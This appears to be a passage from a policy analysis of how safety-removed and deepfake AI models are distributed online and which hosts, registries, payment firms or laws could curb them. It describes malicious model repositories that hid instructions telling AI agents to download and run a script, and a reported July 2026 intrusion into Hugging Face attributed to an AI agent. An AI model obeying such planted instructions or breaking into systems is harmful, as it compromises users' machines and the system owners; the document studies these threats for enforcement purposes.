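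These descriptions would stay on GitHub if the models moved elsewhere, so scattered distribution wouldn't necessarily hide them. But 10a Labs found many of the applications by searching for the names of models, a method that would work less well if distributors used bland names. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search. Criminals who keep their software private were never visible.

Investigators can observe requests directly if they run a service themselves. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics created its own Spaces, pages on Hugging Face where visitors can try a model in a browser. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. These percentages don't describe use in general, because visitors to a free demonstration page may want different things than people who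 download a model do.

This method depends on a public site with many visitors. Someone running a model at home leaves no such record, whether the file came from Hugging Face or a private archive. Outsiders already know almost nothing about private use, so scattering the supply would make little difference to what they know.

### Malware and trust

Users also have to judge distributors, and they can make harmful mistakes. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The title refers to these downloads as victims, but Düzgün acknowledges that the number of downloads is not the number of people affected, and nobody knows how many computers were infected.

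All five repositories advertised "uncensored" or "abliterated" models. Two contained a Windows program that could steal passwords and record the screen. The other three contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script. Loading the files did not start the Windows program, but the model gave users instructions to run a command that would.

The attacker uploaded those two files on 22 and 24 November but added the instruction to display the command only on the 26th. Anyone who tried the models before then would have seen nothing wrong, although the program was already in them. The altered instruction was also a reason to check the repositories' version histories, which are available to users of a public host but not to people who receive a single file from a stranger.

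Five malicious repositories among roughly 15,000 safety-removed models is a rate of about one in 3,000. The true rate may be higher because Düzgün's tool checks for hidden data and tampered instructions and could miss other kinds of malware. Attackers may favour these models because their users already expect to download altered files from strangers.

All five repositories were on a major host, so they don't show that scattering supply causes malware. Malware also isn't limited to models without safeguards. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found password-stealing software in a repository that imitated an ordinary OpenAI release. That repository had more than 200,000 downloads, over 80 times as many as the five repositories together, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026).

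However, scattering would make malware harder to detect. Düzgün could examine millions of repositories because they were public and in one place, and Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious ones by 29 November. The copy on Ollama was still available that day, with 173 downloads shown on its page. No outsider could run a similar scan across dozens of private archives. But even Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under two gigabytes, according to KIberblick.

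Checking fingerprints does not solve this problem. If an archive had copied one of the malicious files, its copy would have matched the public original and still contained the Windows program. Users would have to trust whoever made the file as well as whoever stored it.

That need for trust may limit fragmentation. People who lose a familiar repackager might stop downloading, or move to another established account, because they fear malware from unknown ones. Nobody has measured whether reports of malware change what people download. Losing a familiar source would also hurt people with legitimate reasons to use these models, such as security researchers.

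### When total downloads fall and unseen downloads rise

Suppose a host closes several leading accounts. Suppose also that researchers can see every download on public hosts and none elsewhere, and that criminals make a small minority of the downloads but try harder than other users to find a replacement.

| Monthly downloads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On public hosts | 10,000 | 4,000 | −60% |
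| Elsewhere | 500 | 2,500 | +400% |
| **Total** | **10,500** | **6,500** | **−38%** |
| By criminals, on public hosts | 200 | 40 | −80% |
| By criminals, elsewhere | 50 | 200 | +300% |
| **By criminals, total** | **250** | **240** | **−4%** |

The closures reduce total downloads even though unseen downloads rise fivefold, but by less than researchers would think from the public figures.

The figures for criminals are worse. Their downloads hardly change, but the share on public hosts drops from 80% to 17%. Researchers would not notice this drop, because in reality nobody could tell which downloads were made by criminals. The result depends on criminals being unusually persistent, which is plausible because the most active users of drug markets were the quickest to find new markets. If the people who moved were mostly collectors, researchers would lose sight of many downloads but few dangerous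 ones.

The loss of information also matters less if nobody was acting on it. Hugging Face disabled the malicious repositories within days of Düzgün's scan, but the deepfake models that 404 Media reported were still online more than a week later. Making models like those harder to find does little harm to enforcement if the host would have left them up anyway, though it does make research harder.

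Researchers could check for hidden downloads with a measure that doesn't depend on where people get their models, such as the number of new applications that use them. If public downloads fell by 60% but new applications using the same models fell by only 10%, developers would probably be getting the models elsewhere or using copies they already had. Researchers could tell which by looking at applications built on models released after the closures, since nobody would have had old copies of those.

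## Which distributors to act against, and by what means

A host, regulator or police force with limited time has to choose whether to act against the accounts that make unsafe models, the accounts that repackage them, the sites that store them, the registries that users install them from or the companies that process payments. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* comes closest to recommending a target. 10a Labs calls repackaging "the ecosystem's narrowest point" because three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, while more than a thousand accounts produce the models.

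### The case for repackagers

10a Labs reasons that closing a producer's account leaves other people's copies online, and that application developers rarely use a model until somebody has compressed it. Acting against a few large repackagers should therefore affect more of the supply than the same effort against producers.

The argument is weakest where it infers future shares from current ones. An account can hold 36% of the copies because repackaging models is difficult, or because it accepts requests so readily that nobody else bothers. It would be hard to replace only in the first case. At least 1,011 accounts have already repackaged a safety-removed model, which suggests that the work is not very difficult.

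If other publishers offered 61% of the largest repackager's 2,905 models, as they did for the popular ordinary models in *EvoCache*, closing its account would leave roughly 1,130 models without a compressed version. That would remove 14% of all copies, compared with 36% if no other publisher offered any of the models. The true figure is probably higher, since fewer people compress obscure models. But if each replacement took an hour of computer time, ten volunteers could make 1,130 of them in five days, provided the originals were still online, though winning the trust of the account's users would take longer.

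Sokhansanj attributed only 10.1% of downloads to compressed models, yet a single repackager served 21.5%. Unless that account also published many full-size models, the method must have missed a lot of compressed ones. Repackagers therefore probably matter more than the 10.1% suggests, which seems to weaken one objection to targeting them.

Closing accounts also removes ordinary models. 10a Labs estimates that safety-removed models make up 80% of the largest repackager's output, so closing that account would delete one ordinary model for every four safety-removed ones. The third-largest account has 364 safety-removed models out of more than 26,000, so closing it would delete about 70 ordinary models for every safety-removed one. 10a Labs gives that account's safety-removed share as 6%, but those counts give about 1.4%. If the 80% figure is also too high, closing the largest account would harm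 lawful users more than it appears to. Deleting selected files would avoid most of this harm.

### What network studies add

Criminologists have studied a similar problem by simulating the removal of people from criminal networks. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) used Dutch police intelligence on people involved in growing and selling cannabis. They compared several choices of target, such as the people with the most contacts, those who connected otherwise separate groups, or those with particular roles in production. The remaining members of the simulated network then replaced the people removed, under different assumptions about how they find replacements.

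The network usually recovered, and it could become more efficient than before. For example, in a chain of five people, A to E, where each knows only the next, a message from A to E takes four steps. If police arrest C, and B and D find each other, the message takes three.

"Efficient" here means that members can reach each other in fewer steps. Duijn and colleagues did not measure whether more cannabis reached customers. The results also depend on the rules for finding replacements, which are hard to check against real arrests. Greater efficiency also exposes the network, because members with more direct contacts are easier for police to trace. Duijn and colleagues conclude that disruption takes sustained effort and works best early, before the network has reorganized.

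Model distributors should recover more easily than cannabis growers in one respect. A grower who loses a broker has to find someone else trustworthy to deal with, whereas a repackager needs only the address of a producer's public page. If a repackager disappeared, some producers would probably compress their own models, as 24% already do, which would shorten the supply chain. It is harder to rebuild the connections between distributors and ordinary users, who are used to looking in one place. Hosts and registries control most of these connections.

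### Registries, payment firms and hosts

Ollama's registry is an attractive target because 43% of the applications that 10a Labs found mention it, and it offers the widely used Dolphin models by default. Removing these models from the registry would break the installation instructions for new users. Researchers could still download the files elsewhere, so the harm to lawful users would be fairly small.

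The effect might also be small, because Ollama can install compressed models directly from Hugging Face, and a developer could often repair an application by changing one line. The people most likely to give up are beginners who copy a command from a web page and don't know what to do when it fails. The ban on booter advertisements on HackForums seems to have worked similarly, by making services harder to find while leaving them running.

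Payment firms can put strong pressure on a few distributors but none on the rest, because most producers and repackagers give their models away. They pushed Civitai into changing its rules, and they could probably do the same to a company that sells access to an uncensored model. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko et al., 2011) found that three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods studied, and banks are much harder to replace than websites. Payment firms also have little reason to distinguish carefully between illegal content and content that embarrasses them, so lawful sites may lose service as well.

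Only a host can remove a model and all its copies on the site at once. It doesn't have to predict which account users will move to next, as long as it keeps checking for new uploads.

| Target | Share of supply | How hard it is to replace | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | 22 accounts made 31% of the originals | Easy, with about 92 new producers a month | Loss of the altered models, which some people use lawfully |
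| Repackagers | Three accounts made 52% of the copies | The files are easy to replace, an account's reputation less so | Sometimes thousands of ordinary models |
| Default registries | 43% of applications mention Ollama | Hard to match for beginners, easy to avoid for developers | Fairly small, since the files stay online elsewhere |
| Payment firms | Unknown, since most models are free | Hard for paid services, irrelevant to hobbyists | Possibly large, if firms also refuse legal content |
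| Hosts | Most of the supply that researchers have counted | Hard for casual users, easy for collectors | Small if the host deletes selected files, enormous if it closes |

Ollama's 43% share and the three repackagers' 52% share measure different things, so they don't show which matters more. The table does suggest that hosts are the best place to act, with registries as a useful addition, because both can make unsafe models inconvenient to obtain without anyone having to identify and pursue hundreds of accounts. But hosts can do this only if they can tell which files to delete.

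### Who uses these models lawfully

The decision to act against distributors is fairly easy for deepfake models designed to make sexual pictures, because the person depicted has almost never agreed. It is harder for language models with their safeguards removed. 10a Labs classed 25% of the applications it found as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous, meaning they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. Of all the applications, 16% process documents, and users could have innocent reasons for wanting such a program not to refuse. For example, a lawyer sorting evidence in a murder case or a moderator summarizing threats may otherwise run into refusals constantly.

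10a Labs correctly replies that the developers of ambiguous applications chose to remove the safeguards, but that choice doesn't show that they intended harm. If a tenth of the ambiguous applications were harmful, the harmful share would be about a third. If half were, it would be 63%. It could also be below 25%, since some tools that look malicious may belong to people who test security with the owner's permission. These are shares of applications, and nobody knows how many people use each one.

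Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool that automated removing refusals from models, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped establish how refusal works inside a model, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether hosts should allow the modified models. Arditi's hesitation deserves some weight because he understands the technique well and, unlike Weidmann, has no tool to defend.

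In July 2026, an AI agent broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The company asked leading commercial models to help analyse the logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). OpenAI said that two of its models had carried out the intrusion, as Taha (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*. The episode is a good argument for letting defenders run models that won't refuse them, but a weaker one for safety-removed models, because nothing in SiliconANGLE's account indicates that anyone had altered GLM-5.2.

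Alan Woodward objects less to altered models existing than to their being "available to one and all". He called Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and wants discussions with the company. Woodward and Weidmann could both be right, since a security researcher can tolerate more inconvenience than a host currently imposes. Hugging Face already lets publishers make users accept conditions before downloading, but a tick-box alone would stop hardly anyone. If the company required this step for every model with its safeguards removed and also checked who was asking, researchers would lose some time and privacy, and many casual users would probably leave. Criminals could still lie, or get a copy from someone who had passed the check.

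### What Hugging Face prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without consent and any sexual content involving minors. The company explained in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it wanted to emphasize consent, including people's consent to how others represent their identity. This gives it a clear reason to delete sexual deepfake models, but it has often left them up.

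The policy also prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. It is unclear how this applies to safety-removed models because, as Stokel-Walker points out, a model without safeguards was not necessarily designed for an attack. Whether the same weights break the rule might depend on whether their name advertises hacking. Hugging Face's decision in October to remove one altered GLM-5.3 and leave a nearly identical one online is consistent with this reading.

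Another clause, recorded in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, seems to go further. It requires people to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their uploads could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The service labels this a duty on Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. If it does, removing a model's refusals without adding any other protection looks like a breach, because those refusals are one of the main things stopping it from writing terrorist propaganda. Hugging Face evidently doesn't enforce the clause that way, since thousands of such models remain on the site.

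Enforcement relies heavily on complaints. In 2025 a spokesperson answered Transformer's questions about deepfake models by inviting people to report them. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This makes the process transparent, but it also alerts the uploader and anyone else watching, who can save the files before a moderator decides. People can report by email instead. A host that wanted to avoid another rescue like the one after Civitai's announcement would keep some complaints private until it had acted.

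The site also runs models for visitors in its Spaces. For *Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks on 25 June 2026. It then used a language model to review the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked users' prompts or uploaded pictures.

The 3% covers only safeguards that the Spaces' authors had written into their code, and would miss any filter that Hugging Face applied across the site or that a model contained. AI Forensics therefore also tested nine of the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a person. Seven of them undressed the person in response to a plain request. In the week when the group ran its own Spaces, it received 1,081 different requests. Judging by the percentages it reported, about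 53 of these asked for sexual images of a minor. The Spaces returned only an error message, so they produced no pictures.

These applications may be a better target than the model files. Closing one doesn't delete the model's weights, but it stops people who have no computer that can run the model, and anyone who replaces the application must pay for computing power. Acting against applications also disrupts lawful users less, because an author can add a filter and keep the application open. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, and used it to find more Spaces that can. Hugging Face has access to every Space and far more money, so it could presumably do the same.

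GitHub, which hosts many of the applications built on these models, prohibits projects that are designed for or encourage making non-consensual sexual images, child abuse material or terrorist propaganda. It considers how a project is configured as well as how its owner markets it. Checking the configuration makes it harder to evade the rule by renaming a project, but this works less well for a bare model file, which has little configuration to examine.

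### Which laws reach a model

Most laws on sexual deepfakes concern images. In Britain, for example, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force, on 6 February 2026, an offence of creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without consent. Someone who only supplied the model would not obviously have committed this offence.

Britain closed much of that gap on 29 June 2026, when section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect. It is now an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use in generating intimate images of people, with a maximum sentence of three years. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, which seems broad enough to cover model weights, and the definition does not require payment. In February, ministers described the clause as a ban on nudification tools (Hanson and Levitt,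 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

A model counts if a reasonable person would consider that the supplier offered it for this use. An add-on that reproduces an actress's likeness would probably count if it were stored among pornographic models. One that reproduces only her face and is published with ordinary portraits might not, even though a user could combine it with a pornographic image model. The supplier also has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent images being made without consent.

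A host doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's model if it didn't know what the model was and removes it promptly on finding out. Once a journalist has sent it a list of such models, the host can hardly claim not to know about them. But the exemption also gives hosts a reason not to scan for these models, because they would have to remove any they found. The offence covers acts committed abroad by UK nationals and organizations formed under UK law, so prosecutors might also struggle to reach an American who uploads a model to an American site.

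The same Act creates a tougher offence for models made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. It covers possession as well as supply and carries up to five years in prison. A ban on possession makes it risky to keep an existing private copy, which a ban on supply would not cover. The government had not brought these provisions into force by late August 2026. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate power to let approved organizations possess such models for testing.

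Regulation 2026/1744 amended the EU's AI Act to prohibit marketing, putting into service or using AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to Abreu Advogados in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended for this purpose and, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images if the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions.

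The word "systems" may let many distributors escape. Under a recital to the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A Hugging Face Space that undresses people is plainly a system, but a repository that contains only an add-on probably isn't. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the criticism that a ban on apps overlooks the tools further up the supply chain. That criticism is mostly right about such repositories but goes too far for Spaces. It is uncertain whether a regulator would hold Hugging Face responsible for a Space, or only the person who built it.

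The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models barely apply to people who remove safeguards. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat someone who alters a model as its new provider only if the alteration used more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than a $1,200 alteration uses.

American federal law is narrower still, as it doesn't seem to prohibit supplying the model itself. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. If a deepfake model's page showed a sexual sample image, the host would have to delete the image but could leave the model. California's AB 621, which took effect in January 2026, lets people sue companies that knowingly help sexual-deepfake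 services operate, so it could reach hosts and payment firms. But hosts may argue that a federal statute, Section 230, protects them from liability for what users upload.

None of these measures bans language models with their safeguards removed as such. Older laws on hacking tools might apply to some of them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it to break into computers. Advertising a model for attacks is some evidence of that belief, although "offensive" security work is legal with the system owner's permission. EU countries have similar offences but generally require proof of intent.

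| | Supplying a sexual deepfake model | Supplying a safety-removed language model | What a host must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | An offence since June 2026 | An offence only in special cases, such as supplying a hacking tool | Remove a deepfake model promptly once it knows |
| European Union | Banned since December 2026 if it is part of an AI system, unclear if it is only a file | No general ban, but national laws on hacking tools may apply | Act on illegal content once it knows of it, or risk liability |
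| United States | No federal ban, some state liability | No federal ban | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours |

The strongest legal basis for removing models covers sexual deepfakes in Britain. A government that wanted Hugging Face to delete every language model with its safeguards removed would need a new law or the company's cooperation.

### Threatening the worst conduct first

In *Surgical Strikes in the Drug Wars* (2011), Mark Kleiman proposed that Mexico focus its limited enforcement on one trafficking organization at a time. The government would identify the most violent organization, announce that it would concentrate on destroying it, and then move on to the next most violent. Each group would have a reason to avoid being the most violent. Lessing's finding that conditional crackdowns work better than unconditional ones supports the general idea.

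Suppose two hosts each save $1 million by ignoring a rule, the penalty for a host that gets caught is $1.5 million, and a regulator can pursue only one of them. If it picks at random, each host faces an expected penalty of $750,000, which is less than it saves, so both keep ignoring the rule. Now suppose the regulator announces that it will pursue the first host, and the second only if the first complies. The first is certain to be penalized more than it saves if it ignores the rule, so it complies. The second then faces the same certainty and complies too, so the regulator penalizes neither.

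Threatening a distributor with a penalty works only if the regulator can see violations, the penalty exceeds the gain, and the distributor can't escape it. An anonymous producer with one model can escape because it loses nothing by opening a new account. A large repackager would lose its followers and request page if it had to start again under another name, so a host could let it stay on condition that it stopped copying certain models. If the host intended to close the account anyway, the repackager might as well move everything to an archive.

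Hugging Face is better suited to a strategy of targeting major distributors than any drug cartel was, because it has a legal address, paying customers and a public reputation, and outsiders can test whether it has complied. It would also soon have a much richer owner in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which has agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, as Nvidia's chief executive announced in Huang (2026), *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve it.

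Nvidia would bring money for moderation, and Huang lists safety among the things it could help improve. He also promises to keep the site open to models from every developer, but that promise does not settle what will happen to altered versions. The AI Act's fines for prohibited practices can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. If regulators counted Nvidia's turnover, the purchase would greatly increase the largest possible fine.

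Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist broad restrictions. A portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* estimates that about 70% of Nvidia's revenue comes from seven companies, and argues that cheap, plentiful models would bring it more chip customers. Nvidia's filing on the deal lists government restrictions on open-source models as a risk, according to an automated summary in secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). But unsafe models are a tiny part of what Hugging Face stores, so deleting the worst of them would cost Nvidia almost nothing. A threat limited to those models is therefore much more likely to win Nvidia's cooperation than a threat against open models in general.

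The first models to act against are those for producing child abuse images and sexual deepfakes of real people, because the harm is plain, lawful uses are few and the law is clearest. Models that their publishers advertise for crime could follow. For other models with their safeguards removed, a requirement to identify users would do less damage than a ban while hosts learn how many people have a good reason to want these models.

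Distributors would try to comply in name only, so the condition they must meet has to concern what a model or application does. Hosts can test fairly well for the ability to undress people in images, but much less well for hacking, because criminals and defenders make the same requests. Some distributors would also move to sites with no assets or reputation to threaten. If several large hosts acted together, casual users would have fewer familiar places to go, as happened with the broader British site blocks, but this would not stop members of a private archive.

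The type of legal duty also affects how hard a host tries. Under the British exemption, a host is not liable until it knows about a particular model. The European rule requires the provider of a system to take adequate precautions, so ignorance is a weaker excuse. If that rule changes behaviour, the effect should appear first in Spaces. AI Forensics could repeat its audit in a few months to see whether the share with safeguards has risen above 3%.
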